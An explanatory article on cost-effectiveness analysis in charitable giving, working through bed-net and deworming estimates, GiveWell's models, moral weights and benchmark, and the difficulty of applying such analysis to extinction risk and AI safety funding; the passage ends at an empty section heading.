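# Extending cost-effectiveness analysis from global health to speculative causes

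## What is cost-effectiveness analysis, and why extend it beyond health?

Cost-effectiveness analysis compares uses of money by estimating the expected benefit of each and dividing it by the cost. Health economists developed the method for questions such as whether a ministry with a fixed budget should buy vaccines or tuberculosis drugs. Since 2007, a small group of charity evaluators and foundations have used it to decide where donations should go, starting with health charities. Some later applied it to speculative causes, such as preventing human extinction and research on making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. A cause is speculative when nobody can measure the effect on the final outcome through trials or a track record, so key inputs to the analysis are judgments.

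Health economists usually express the ratio as cost per unit of benefit, such as dollars per death averted, so a lower number is better. Donors who compare charities often use the inverse, benefit per dollar, which gives the same information.

A ratio means little without an alternative to compare it with. *An Introduction to the Main Types of Economic Evaluations* (Turner, Archer and colleagues, 2021) reserves the term "full economic evaluation" for studies that compare at least two courses of action, one of which may be doing nothing. It describes a hypothetical new treatment whose benefits outweigh its cost, so that it deserves funding when assessed alone. But the treatment already in use does more and costs less, so the comparison leads to a recommendation against funding the new one.

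### An example with bed nets

Insecticide-treated bed nets protect sleeping children from the mosquitoes that carry malaria. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2017) reprints a passage about them from the philosopher Peter Singer's book *The Life You Can Save*. One charity claimed that a $10 net saves a life, but most children who receive a net would have survived without it. The economist Jeffrey Sachs allowed for this and estimated that a hundred nets save one child a year and that a net lasts about five years. On those figures, a hundred nets costing $1,000 save five children, at $200 each. Singer adds that even this estimate is based on nets delivered, and that nobody could say how many of them were hung over a bed.

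Trials provide firmer evidence to start from. *Essential interventions for child health* cites a Cochrane review, a systematic survey of trials, which found that nets save about 5.5 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected (95% confidence interval 3.39 to 7.67). Suppose a donor spends $10,000 on 1,000 nets and each protects one child for five years. The nets would avert about 27.5 deaths, at about $364 per death. The other inputs in this example are invented to show what the terms mean.

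Some nets stay in their packets. If families use 80% of them, the total falls to 22 deaths averted.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the health ministry would have bought the same nets without the donor. *Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened with the funding and what would have happened without it. The donor's impact on malaria is therefore zero if the ministry would have bought the nets, and 22 deaths averted if it wouldn't have. *Expected value* is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Half of 22 plus half of zero is 11, so the expected cost is $909 per death averted. This is an average across the two cases, so no single grant averts exactly 11 deaths. A donor who makes many such grants can expect to average about 11 deaths averted per grant only if the probabilities are about right.

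The *marginal dollar* is the next dollar given, and its effect may differ from the average effect of the dollars before it. Suppose the first 1,000 nets went where malaria was worst, and the next 1,000 would go to a district with half as many malaria deaths. The second batch would cost $10,000 and avert 5.5 deaths in expectation, or $1,818 per death averted. The average across both batches is $1,212, which makes the next donation look more cost-effective than it is.

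A *DALY*, or disability-adjusted life year, is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Programmes avert DALYs, so a lower cost per DALY is better. *Lives saved from malaria prevention in Africa* estimates that nets cost $2,770 per life saved, or $111 per DALY averted, which implies about 25 DALYs for each child's death. At 25 DALYs per death, the donor's first batch averts 275 DALYs at roughly $36 each.

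Real estimates of the cost per life saved are higher than in the example. GiveWell estimates, based on 2021 data, that its top charities save a life for roughly $3,500 to $5,500. Estimates also differ widely depending on what the analyst chooses to count, even here, where there are randomised trials to draw on. *Effect of Investment in Malaria Control on Child Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa* estimates 0.625 lives saved per 1,000 additional nets, about a ninth of the trial figure. Its model counted all nets handed out, whether or not a child slept under them, and included only deaths attributable to malaria.

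### A common unit for unlike programmes

Dollars per malaria case averted can be used to rank two malaria programmes, but not to rank a malaria programme against a tuberculosis programme, because the benefits come in different units. DALYs and the closely related quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts healthy years gained, solve this problem by putting illness and death on one scale. Economists call studies that use such a scale cost-utility analyses, though Turner and colleagues note that in practice people call these cost-effectiveness analyses too.

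Comparing health with income takes another step. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness*, a page on the methods of a large American grantmaker, asks whether it is better to raise 100,000 people's incomes by 10% for a year or to prevent 1,000 cases of tuberculosis. It measures benefits in a unit equal to the value of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It assumes that a given percentage rise in income is worth the same to rich and poor people, so a dollar is worth about 100 units to someone who earns $500 a year. It values a year of healthy life at 100,000 units.

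With those two settings, a 10% rise is worth a little under 4,800 units per person, or about 477 million units for all 100,000 people. That equals nearly 4,800 healthy years, so preventing the tuberculosis is better if each case would have taken away more than about 4.8 years of healthy life.

The answer depends heavily on the exchange rate between health and money. Most of the studies that Coefficient Giving consulted found people willing to give up between six months' and ten years' income for one more healthy year, which is $25,000 to $500,000 at the reference income. For prevention to come out ahead, each tuberculosis case must take away about one healthy year at the top of that range, or about 19 at the bottom. A common unit makes the comparison possible, but the result looks like a measurement even though it depends on a contestable value judgment. GiveWell makes the same kind of choice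 through its moral weights, the numbers a model assigns to one kind of benefit relative to another.

### Benefit per dollar, and whether the benefit is worth the money

Cost-effectiveness analysis is easily confused with cost-benefit analysis, which values benefits as well as costs in money. A programme passes a cost-benefit analysis if its benefits exceed its costs, or equivalently if its benefit-cost ratio is above one.

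In the bed-net example, a donor can conclude from the figure of $909 per death averted that nets are more cost-effective than a programme that needs $2,000 to avert a death. To judge whether averting a death is worth $909, somebody must put a dollar value on averting a death. The US Office of Technology Assessment made this distinction in 1980, in a passage that Culyer and Chalkidou (2019) quote in *Economic Evaluation for Health Investments En Route to Universal Health Coverage*. The Office said that cost-benefit analysis could compare projects as different as dams and hospitals, while cost-effectiveness analysis could directly compare only programmes with similar objectives.

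Economists disagree about whether cost-effectiveness analysis or cost-benefit analysis is the better guide in health. Brent (2023), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis versus Cost-Effectiveness Analysis from a Societal Perspective in Healthcare*, argues that cost-effectiveness analysis has limited validity for deciding whether spending is socially worthwhile, and that cost-benefit analysis is the right tool for that. Turner and colleagues point out that cost-benefit analysis can favour treatments for the diseases of the rich, because one common way to price a benefit is to ask what people would pay for it, and richer people would pay more. Culyer and Chalkidou prefer cost-effectiveness analysis for poorer countries, partly because it requires less data, but they concede that it does not avoid money values altogether. A health service that uses it still needs a threshold price for health, such as £20,000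 per QALY, above which it normally refuses to pay.

Knowing whether a project's benefits exceed its costs is less useful to a donor with a fixed sum to give away. A project that returns six times its cost is a poor choice if another returns sixty. This limitation matters a good deal for speculative causes, because anyone who values humanity's survival at many trillions of dollars can make almost any project that might protect it pass a cost-benefit test. Passing the test doesn't help the donor choose between two such projects, or between either of them and bed nets.

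Cost-benefit ratios are also easy to misread. Turner and colleagues describe a review that found a median return of 14.3 to 1 for public health programmes. Many readers thought this meant that each pound spent would save the public sector £14.30 in cash, but much of the return was the estimated value of better health. Coefficient Giving's multiples, such as "3,000x", can be misread in the same way, because they express welfare in a money-like unit rather than money that anyone receives.

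### From health economics to AI grants

The 1980 report was an early guide to cost-effectiveness analysis in medicine. Culyer and Chalkidou list later guides from Canada, Britain, the World Health Organization and elsewhere, all recommending the method for allocating scarce health resources. The World Bank developed the DALY in 1990, according to the York Health Economics Consortium (YHEC) glossary entry *Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs)* (2016). By the 2000s cost-effectiveness analysis dominated global health. Culyer and Chalkidou cite a review of 204 economic evaluations from poorer countries between 2000 and 2013, covering vaccines, tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, of which only two were presented as cost-benefit analyses.

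GiveWell brought this work to private donors. According to GiveWell, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left their jobs in 2007, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and set up GiveWell as a full-time project to find outstanding charities. It relied at first on the cost-effectiveness figures in a large reference work on disease control in developing countries. In 2011 its staff examined one of those figures and found errors that made it wrong by a factor of about 100. GiveWell has since done its own analysis for the grants it considers. It publishes the details when it recommends a grant and warns readers not to take the results literally.

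GiveWell's work also began to extend to other causes in 2011. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were starting a foundation called Good Ventures and wanted advice on giving away a fortune. With GiveWell, they formed GiveWell Labs, which could investigate any cause, while GiveWell went on recommending proven health charities to individual donors. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017, shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in 2019, and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* dates its first work on global catastrophic risks to 2013. Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its funding of AI safety to 2015 and puts its total giving with Tuna and Moskovitz at over $4 billion.

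One reason to extend cost-effectiveness analysis beyond health is that a foundation free to fund anything has to divide its money between causes, and a rough estimate of good done per dollar lets it compare work on lead paint with work on malaria. Expected value also lets a foundation consider long shots that it would have to reject if it required proof. Coefficient Giving values a 10% chance of returning 30,000 times the outlay the same as a near-certain return of 3,000 times, and will fund either. Some problems may also be neglected because the benefits of solving them are diffuse. Coefficient Giving argues that AI safety is short of private money because AI companies collect the rewards of faster progress while others bear most of the risks.

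Some of the donors who took up extinction and AI as causes are also *longtermist*, meaning they give great weight to effects on people who may live in the far future. On that view, the possible benefit is so large that even a very small chance of securing it can account for most of a cause's estimated value.

### Where the trials stop

One of Coefficient Giving's examples is more speculative than bed nets but less so than preventing extinction. A team proposed a cheap portable scanner to detect lead in paint. No trial could show in advance what the scanner would achieve, so the staff listed the steps needed for success. Regulatory bodies would have to validate it, national regulators would have to use it, and its use would have to reduce the lead in paint. The staff estimated a probability for each step, multiplied, and arrived at a 0.16% reduction in the global burden of lead. That is about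 23,000 years of healthy life for $350,000, or about $15 per healthy year. The probabilities are guesses, but people can later measure whether lead levels have fallen. After Bangladesh acted against contaminated turmeric, for example, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Analysts often measure reductions in this risk in *basis points*, or hundredths of a percentage point. For example, a fall in the probability of existential catastrophe from 10% to 9.99% is one basis point. With about eight billion people alive, lowering extinction risk by one basis point averts about 800,000 deaths in expectation, before counting anyone not yet born.

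Whether a $100 million programme of AI safety research would be more cost-effective than GiveWell's top charities depends on how much it would lower the risk of extinction. If it lowers the risk by one basis point, it averts deaths at $125 each and is many times better than those charities. If it lowers the risk by a hundredth of a basis point, each death averted costs $12,500 and the health charities are better.

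No trial can measure how much research into preventing a catastrophe lowers the probability of human extinction. A trial of bed nets can compare villages that receive nets with villages that do not, but there is no comparison group for humanity as a whole. Waiting would not settle the question either. A safe century could mean that the research helped or that the danger was never real, and after a catastrophe there may be no one left to evaluate the research. Researchers can count intermediate results, such as papers published or safety rules adopted, but how much those results lower the probability of extinction remains a judgment.

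When the goal is to lower the probability of global catastrophe, Coefficient Giving finds formal analysis of single grants "less illuminating" and relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking. But a funder who prefers one research grant to another because it will do more to prevent catastrophe is still judging which grant lowers the risk more per dollar, even without writing down a number.

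## How does GiveWell build an estimate?

GiveWell starts with a sum of money and works out how many people it will reach. It multiplies that number by the harm each person would otherwise suffer and by the share of that harm the programme prevents. It then converts the result into a common unit, compares it with a benchmark, and corrects for what other funders would have done.

The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), one of GiveWell's top charities, buys insecticide-treated nets for national campaigns. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* explains a $96 million grant from December 2024 for about 35 million nets in four countries. The table shows the model's steps for Nigeria, starting from an arbitrary $1 million.

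| Input | Best guess | Result so far | Final estimate if the input is at the low or high end of its range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per child under five sleeping under a net | $20.20 | 49,500 children | 12x to 20x |
| Share who would have slept under a net anyway | 22% | 38,500 additional children | 14x to 16x |
| Years of protection | 1.2 | 46,000 child-years of protection | 10x to 19x |
| Yearly death rate from malaria, under five | 0.68% | 315 deaths expected without the nets | 7x to 22x |
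| Reduction in those deaths | 55% | 170 deaths averted | 12x to 18x |

The last column is in multiples of GiveWell's benchmark, and the best guess for Nigeria is 15x. The low and high ends are 25th and 75th percentiles, so GiveWell's staff think the true value is as likely to be inside the range as outside it. These ranges express the staff's own uncertainty and are not statistical intervals from a study.

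### Where the inputs come from

A net costs less than $5 to buy and deliver, but getting one more child under five to sleep under a net costs about $20. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) shows why, with figures for Uganda. Each net costs $4.25. Households use 63% of the nets, 1.8 people sleep under each net in use, and 17% of the population is under five. It therefore takes about five nets to cover one child under five, which costs about $22. GiveWell counts the benefits to older people later in the model.

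Some children would have got a net anyway from a clinic, a school or a shop. GiveWell describes its data on this as sparse and of low quality. It puts the share at 22% for Nigeria in its model summary but 15% elsewhere in the same write-up. Using the lower figure would raise the final estimate by about 9%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Net distribution campaigns usually take place every three years, but GiveWell counts only 1.2 years of effective protection in Nigeria because nets tear, go missing and lose their insecticide.

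The death rate affects the result more than any other input. Records of the cause of death are unreliable in countries with a lot of malaria, so GiveWell relies on statistical models. Its main source is the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates deaths from each cause in every country. GiveWell then adds deaths that malaria causes indirectly, for example by weakening a child who dies of something else. In 2023 it assumed 0.75 indirect deaths for every direct one, and called this a highly uncertain best guess. It also adjusts for whether the districts that will receive nets have more malaria than the rest of the country. Local data are noisy, so GiveWell makes only half of the adjustment they suggest in Chad and Zambia, and only a quarter in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC).

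The effect of nets has the strongest support. A 2018 review of 23 randomised trials, described in GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Long-Lasting Insecticide-Treated Nets (LLINs)* (2021), found that distributing nets reduced malaria cases by 45%. From this, GiveWell estimates that full effective coverage reduces malaria deaths among small children by 68%. The figure for Nigeria is 55%, about a fifth lower. GiveWell's 2023 model also reduces the estimated effect by between 4% and 33%, depending on the place and the type of net, because mosquitoes are becoming more resistant to the insecticide.

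### From deaths averted to a multiple of the benchmark

At this stage the model gives about $5,875 per child's death averted. GiveWell assigns 116 units of value to averting the death of a child under five from malaria, where one unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. Dividing 116 by $5,875 gives roughly 0.02 units per dollar. The benchmark is about 0.003 units per dollar, or 0.0034 in GiveWell's older worksheets, so averting young children's deaths alone provides about 6 times the benchmark value per dollar.

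GiveWell then adds two other benefits. Deaths averted among older children and adults make up 20% of the modelled total for Nigeria, and higher incomes in later life make up 30%. Deaths averted among young children make up the remaining half, so the total is about 12x.

GiveWell bases its estimate of the income benefit on two historical studies of malaria eradication, in the Americas and in India, which found that children who grew up without malaria earned more as adults. After discounting these results, GiveWell estimates that each case of childhood malaria averted raises adult income by 0.6% for 40 years. The discount was 70% in the 2023 model. Part of it is a replicability adjustment, a deduction for the chance that a perfect repeat of a study would find a smaller effect. GiveWell wrote in 2023 that it was nervous about basing so much of the estimated benefit on such speculative evidence.

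GiveWell then raises its estimate for nets by 53%, to about 18x, to account for benefits and downsides that are hard to model precisely. In its model of malaria medicine, the benefits outside the main calculation include avoided illness and medical bills. GiveWell next deducts 4% for factors specific to AMF, bringing the estimate for nets to about 17x, and 15% for the response of other funders, bringing it to 15x. With the same two deductions, and counting people of all ages, saving a life costs about $4,300.

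The case for the grant depends partly on the less certain additions. Without the income benefit, the estimate for Nigeria would be between 10x and 11x. Without the 53% increase, it would be just under 10x. With neither, it would rest on the trials alone and be under 7x, below the 8x GiveWell required from its top charities at the time. Leaving out both would undervalue the grant, though, because nets clearly prevent illness as well as death.

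### What other funders would have done

If GiveWell pays for nets, another funder may spend its money on something else. GiveWell calls this "funging", from "fungible". The other funders of nets are mainly the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and the US President's Malaria Initiative.

The size of the deduction depends on how likely the other funder is to withdraw and how much good its money would do elsewhere. GiveWell put the chance of displacement in Chad at 25% and estimated that the Global Fund's average programme was worth about 5x. If a grant worth 14x displaces money that then does 5x elsewhere, about 64% of the benefit is lost. A 25% chance of that loss gives an expected loss of 16%, which matches GiveWell's deduction for Chad.

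Malaria medicine is a second example. Where malaria is seasonal, health workers give young children a monthly course of medicine during the dangerous months. GiveWell (2024) estimates what $3,000 spent on this in Nigeria achieves. At $1.37 a course, the money buys 2,189 courses, enough to protect 498 children for a season. Without the medicine, about 2.9 children would die of malaria during those months, counting older children who benefit because the disease spreads less. The medicine prevents 46% of those deaths, or 1.3. GiveWell lowers this to 1.0 to account for how other funders respond.

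A grant can buy many more nets than it adds. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes the organization's largest grant, $276 million approved in May 2026 for 92 million nets in the DRC. GiveWell counts only 46 million of these nets as additional because it expected the Global Fund to spend about $115 million on buying and delivering nets if the grant were not made. With the grant, the Global Fund can spend that money on delivering the nets that AMF buys. The grant therefore costs $3 per net bought, or $6 per additional net.

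Nobody can observe what the other funders would have done, so for Nigeria, GiveWell relied on interviews and past budgets. It concluded that its grant would shorten the gap between campaigns in ten states from 48–55 months to about 40. Soon after, in 2025, the United States cut funding for the President's Malaria Initiative, which changed the counterfactual.

### How GiveWell chose its moral weights

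The 116 units for averting a young child's death are a moral weight, which studies of malaria can't determine. GiveWell (2025) lists weights of 84 for averting the death of a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old, 86 for a forty-year-old and 12 for someone over 80. Averting a year of healthy life lost to disability is worth 2.3. Averaging the weights over the ages at which people die of malaria gives 116 for young children and 73 for people over five.

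In 2008 GiveWell preferred to let donors decide how much weight to give different outcomes. By 2017 it was combining the personal values of its staff, and by early 2019 this method gave a weight of 48 to a child's death and 85 to an adult's. But the staff knew little about the lives of the people the programmes reached, and the weights changed as employees joined and left.

GiveWell paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. Compared with GiveWell's staff, the respondents put more value on averting deaths relative to raising incomes. They also valued young children's lives more than adults' lives, whereas the staff had done the opposite. GiveWell changed its weights for young children's and adults' lives to 100 each.

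The survey in Ghana and Kenya helped set the exchange rate between lives and income, but it gave no useful detail about narrower age groups. In 2020 GiveWell therefore asked roughly 70 of its largest donors how they would compare lives at different ages. For this comparison, GiveWell now gives 60% of the weight to the donors' answers, 30% to the years of life lost at each age, and 10% to the views of one staff member near the staff median. GiveWell says it remains unsatisfied with the method, which it describes as a set of ad hoc projects without a clear rationale.

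Changing only the moral weights in the Nigerian model to those from early 2019 lowers the estimate from 15x to about 11x, with the facts about malaria unchanged.

GiveWell gives an example in which doubling the value of consumption erases the difference between two programmes. A life-saving programme starts at 10x the benchmark, and a programme that raises incomes starts at 6x. The income programme doubles to 12x. The life-saving programme rises by only about 20%, also to 12x, because a small part of its benefit is higher income in later life. This simplified example holds the benchmark fixed. The benchmark is itself a gain in consumption, so its value would double too, and the programmes would instead tie at 6x.

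Readers who disagree with the weights can enter their own values in the "Anyone" column of GiveWell's older workbook and see how the results change.

### The benchmark, and why it is no longer GiveDirectly

GiveWell (2026) defines the benchmark as the good done by giving cash to people living in poverty in low-income countries. It counts only the increase in their consumption and leaves out effects on health, deaths and the wider local economy. It assumes that recipients live on $2.15 a day, a figure adjusted for local prices, so the amount in actual dollars is lower. Cash transfers produce about 0.003 units per dollar, so doubling one person's consumption for a year costs roughly $330. A programme at 10x the benchmark produces about 0.03 units per dollar.

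Until November 2025, the benchmark was the main programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives poor households cash without conditions, and GiveWell reported results as multiples of "cash". New research then led GiveWell to estimate that this programme was three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. If GiveWell had kept it as the benchmark, every other programme's multiple would have fallen to a third or a quarter of its earlier value, even though those programmes had not changed.

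GiveWell instead tied the benchmark to a fixed gain in consumption, chosen partly because its value is nearly equal to the old benchmark. This keeps old and new multiples comparable, and GiveWell doesn't have to revise the benchmark whenever GiveDirectly changes its programme. But older descriptions of the multiples as comparisons with cash transfers are now misleading. In 2024, GiveWell wrote that nets in Nigeria were 15 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. GiveDirectly's programme is now at 3 to 4 times the benchmark, so the same nets are only about four or five times as cost-effective as that programme.

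### The error of 2011

GiveWell began building its own models because of a hundredfold error in the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (2006). The error affected the estimate for deworming, or treatment for parasitic worms. An error of that size can overturn almost any ranking, and is much larger than the 15-fold difference between nets in Nigeria and the benchmark.

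GiveWell's models include the costs of planning, management and distribution, and use actual costs from past projects where possible. GiveWell publishes the models, so outsiders can check individual inputs as well as the final ratio.

GiveWell's models still depend on outside figures. GiveWell relied almost entirely on the Global Burden of Disease study for malaria deaths until its staff looked for faults in their own research and found that figures from other sources sometimes differed substantially. When GiveWell included those sources for the December 2024 grant, its estimate of malaria deaths rose by 14% in Nigeria and by 72% in Chad.

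### What evidence the method needs

The estimate for nets depends on five assumptions about evidence:

1. Somebody has measured the effect of the programme.
2. The effect is similar in new places, or analysts can adjust for the difference.
3. The funder knows roughly how much death and disease there would be without the programme.
4. The link between money and output is stable enough to predict what a grant will buy.
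5. Delivery repeats, and the funder can monitor it.

The trials measured the effect of nets directly, but most lasted between six months and two years. Many also took place before insecticide resistance became as common as it is now. Applying their results to a new campaign therefore requires judging how much has changed.

For the DRC grant, GiveWell checked this judgment against a national household survey from 2023 and 2024. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* explains that net campaigns reach the provinces at different times, so staff could compare children with recent protection to those without it. According to GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"*, children born in the year after a campaign had 16% lower mortality. GiveWell's model implied a fall of at most about 14% in the rural, high-transmission areas studied.

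The match is encouraging, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, so this comparison alone does not rule out zero effect. Taking all the groups born after a campaign together gave stronger evidence (p = 0.021). GiveWell has paid an independent researcher to repeat the analysis and is reviewing the results.

Baseline rates are harder to check. GiveWell averages three estimates of the share of children in the DRC who die before their fifth birthday (6.8%, 9.0% and 9.3%) to get 8.4%. It estimates that malaria contributes to 56% of those deaths. A study that examined tissue from children who had died in Sierra Leone, where transmission is similarly high, found that malaria contributed to 43% of the deaths. Both figures show that malaria is a leading cause of death, but using the lower one would reduce the estimated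 benefit by about a quarter.

Costs are easier to know, because charities keep accounts and buy the same goods repeatedly. But they vary from place to place. GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) compares two March 2024 grants for malaria medicine. In the Nigerian state of Borno, a season's treatment cost $6 per child and saving a life cost about $3,500. In Togo, the figures were $12 and $6,500. GiveWell therefore models each country or region separately, which also brings its estimates closer to the effect of the marginal dollar.

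Because nets are delivered repeatedly, GiveWell has a chance to correct its model. AMF usually surveys households 9, 18 and 27 months after a campaign. In the DRC's national survey, more than 80% of children under one slept under a net soon after a distribution, about 50% after two years, and about 20% after three. GiveWell used this evidence when it decided to fund campaigns every 24 months instead of every 30 in up to five provinces.

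GiveWell has not always used these opportunities. In December 2024, it acknowledged that it had not followed up on most of its past grants to AMF in any depth. GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* points out that when a program is repeated, GiveWell's models treat each new round of nets or medicine as saving different children. If the same frail children are at risk every year, the models count some of them more than once.

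### How literally GiveWell takes the result

In the September 2026 version of its page on these analyses, GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough" and repeats its warning against taking them literally, but it also calls them the single most important input into its grant recommendations. It builds the models to find large differences between programmes and to make staff think through the relevant issues. When two estimates are close, it gives more weight to other considerations, such as a charity's track record. The models also leave out some things that matter to a decision, including how well an organisation copes with unexpected events and the value of waiting to keep options open.

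GiveWell designs its models mainly to decide whether a programme is above its funding bar, which has been 6x since May 2026, not to rank the programmes that pass. The 16x estimate for the DRC therefore matters because it is above 6x, not because it is higher than the 15x estimate for Nigeria. For the DRC grant, GiveWell's 25th to 75th percentile range was 5.4x to 20.8x. The lower end is below the bar, but GiveWell approved the grant because it judged that most plausible cases were above the bar.

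## What does deworming show about modelling with thin evidence?

GiveWell's estimate for bed nets starts from 23 randomised trials. Its estimate for deworming depends mostly on one experiment that began in Kenya in 1998. Deworming therefore falls between bed nets and work on preventing extinction. Unlike the extinction work, it has a trial behind it, but the most important number in its model is largely a judgment.

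About 1.5 billion people carry worms that spread through soil, and about 200 million have schistosomiasis, which people catch from water. Most infections are light and often cause no symptoms. In a review of the evidence for the charity evaluator SoGive, Lewit-Mendes, Joshi and colleagues put the cost of treatment at about $1 per person. Testing costs more, so mass programmes give the drugs to every child in a school or community. The direct health benefits appear to be small on average. GiveWell recommended deworming mainly because children who take the drugs may earn more as adults.

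### One experiment in Kenya

The economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer studied 75 primary schools in Busia, in western Kenya, with about 32,500 pupils. Fifty of the schools received two to three more years of deworming than the other 25, which started later (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2021). The schools did not join in a strictly random order, although later tests found the groups well balanced.

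In 2004, Miguel and Kremer reported that deworming led to large gains in health and school attendance after one to two years. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Long-run and Intergenerational Impacts of Child Health Gains from Deworming in Kenya* adds that untreated pupils in the same schools, and children living within 3 km of those schools, also had fewer worms and attended more often. Test scores did not improve.

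The researchers then followed about 7,500 of the pupils into adulthood through the Kenya Life Panel Survey, with rounds about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. The twenty-year round had an effective tracking rate of 84%, which is high for a survey of this length. According to *Twenty Year Economic Impacts of Deworming*, people who had received the extra years of treatment spent 14% more on consumption, earned 13% more per hour and worked 9% more hours outside farming. Most of the gains went to men and to people who had been older when treatment began.

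These are large effects for a few dollars' worth of pills, but the estimates are imprecise. Lewit-Mendes and colleagues give a p-value of 0.297 for earnings, so if deworming did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least this big about 30% of the time. The p-value for consumption is 0.058, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold.

Some related findings make chance a less likely explanation. *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas*, a paper by supporters of deworming, describes a study of children who were infants in the Kenyan communities during the experiment. They took no drugs, but ten years later they scored 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations higher on cognitive tests. The gain was nearly twice as large for those with an older sibling likely to have taken the drugs. A study of a separate programme in Uganda also found higher reading and arithmetic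 scores seven to eight years later. But neither study measured adult income.

### The "worm wars" of 2015

In 2015, two teams published reanalyses of the 2004 study, using data that Miguel and Kremer had shared. GiveWell's *New deworming reanalyses and Cochrane review* describes what they found.

Aiken and colleagues found several errors. The most important was in the code for estimating benefits to neighbouring schools, which counted only the nearest 12 schools. After correction, the total effect on attendance fell from 7.5 percentage points to 3.9 and was no longer statistically significant. GiveWell replied that the loss of significance came from a very imprecise estimate for schools 3 to 6 km away. Without those schools, the total effect is significant.

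Davey and colleagues analysed each year of the experiment separately. In the first year, the odds of attendance were 48% higher in treated schools, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% lower to 152% higher. In the second year, they were 23% higher, with an interval from 1% to 51% higher. When the team combined the years, the odds were 82% higher, more than in either year alone. They suspected that the combined figure mixed in a before-and-after comparison of schools that had switched from the control group to treatment. GiveWell found this plausible, but thought it cast doubt only on the size of the attendance effect, not on its existence.

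An updated Cochrane review published at the same time found little evidence that mass deworming improves children's weight, anaemia or test scores in the short run. It excluded the long-term follow-ups, in part because the control schools eventually received treatment too. GiveWell objected that such a rule excludes almost every long-term follow-up, since researchers often have an ethical duty to treat the control group in the end.

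The two sides have since moved closer together on weight. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic* compares the 2019 Cochrane review, which estimates an average gain of 0.11 kg (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.24), with a rival review that estimates 0.13 kg (0.03 to 0.24). Both reviews estimate a small gain, although the Cochrane interval just includes zero.

GiveWell kept its recommendations, arguing that the reanalyses dealt with attendance and its own case depended on income. That is a fair reply to the two reanalyses but a weaker one to the Cochrane review. If deworming barely changes weight, anaemia or test scores, it is hard to see how it could raise earnings by more than a tenth. GiveWell accepted that the missing mechanism makes the income effect less plausible. It also worried that the result might not hold elsewhere, partly because the experiment coincided with the unusual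 weather of El Niño.

GiveWell's main argument for deworming in spite of these doubts was its low price. An early version of the ten-year follow-up put the benefit at $55.26 per child and the cost at $1.07, which would make deworming about 50 times as effective as cash transfers. GiveWell did not believe that figure, but reasoned that deworming could still beat cash transfers even if most of that advantage disappeared. Donors to speculative causes often reason in the same way, but the argument depends on how much they discount the estimate, and it fails if the true effect on income is zero.

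### How an 11% effect becomes 1.4%

GiveWell discounts the Kenyan result with a replicability adjustment, as it does for the studies of malaria and adult income. Alex Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, sets out the calculation:

1. Pooling earnings and consumption across the three survey rounds gives an increase of 0.109 in the natural logarithm of income, or about 11.5%.
2. GiveWell's prior, its belief before seeing this result, is an increase of about 1%.
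3. After weighing the two, GiveWell keeps 13% of the measured effect. Multiplying 0.109 by 0.13 gives 0.014, or about 1.4%.
4. GiveWell assumes that the gain begins eight years after treatment and lasts for 40 years.

The trial result is 9.9 points above GiveWell's prior (10.9 minus 1), but the final estimate is only 0.4 points above the prior. The trial therefore moved GiveWell's estimate about 4% of the way from the prior to the trial result.

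Suppose that weight stays at 4% while the other numbers change. If the surveys had found no effect, the estimate would be about 0.96%, only a third lower than it is now. If GiveWell had doubled its prior to 2% and the surveys had found the same effect, the estimate would be about 2.4%, so doubling the prior changes the estimate more than removing the survey effect does. In practice, a different survey result would probably also change the weight, because GiveWell's method is partly informal, but the estimate still depends mostly on the prior.

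A strong prior isn't necessarily a mistake if good evidence supports it. GiveWell built its prior from evidence on how deworming might raise income. For example, an early staff analysis, *Deworming replicability adjustment (JS)*, tested three possible explanations one at a time. It used only the first two survey rounds, which gave a larger pooled effect of 0.143.

| Possible explanation | Short-run evidence | Estimated income gain | Share of measured effect kept |
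|---|---|---|---|
| Better nutrition | Very small weight gain, fairly precise | 0.54% | 4% |
| Better cognition | No effect found, very imprecise | 2% | 14% |
| More schooling | 0.15 of a year (standard error 0.143) | 2.2% | 16% |

The staff member chose 16%, the highest of the three, because only one explanation needs to be true. But the two higher figures depend a good deal on how little is known. Trials have measured weight fairly well, which makes a large effect through nutrition unlikely. They have measured cognition so poorly that a large effect remains possible, and the Kenyan income data then raise the estimate. Better trials could lower it just by confirming that deworming has little effect on cognition.

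GiveWell based its 13% figure on an analysis of mechanisms like this one, a less formal Bayesian estimate and a qualitative judgment. SoGive's *Mass Deworming Replicability Adjustment* (2022) notes that GiveWell's equivalent adjustment for bed nets keeps 95% of the measured effect.

The 1.4% applies only to the children in the experiment, who had many more worms than most children in today's programmes. According to SoGive, nearly 13% of the Kenyan control group had moderate or heavy infections. The figure was about 1.3% in the areas where GiveWell's recommended programmes worked in 2022. The models therefore need a further discount for places with fewer worms, and choosing its size requires more judgment.

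### Do the gains fade?

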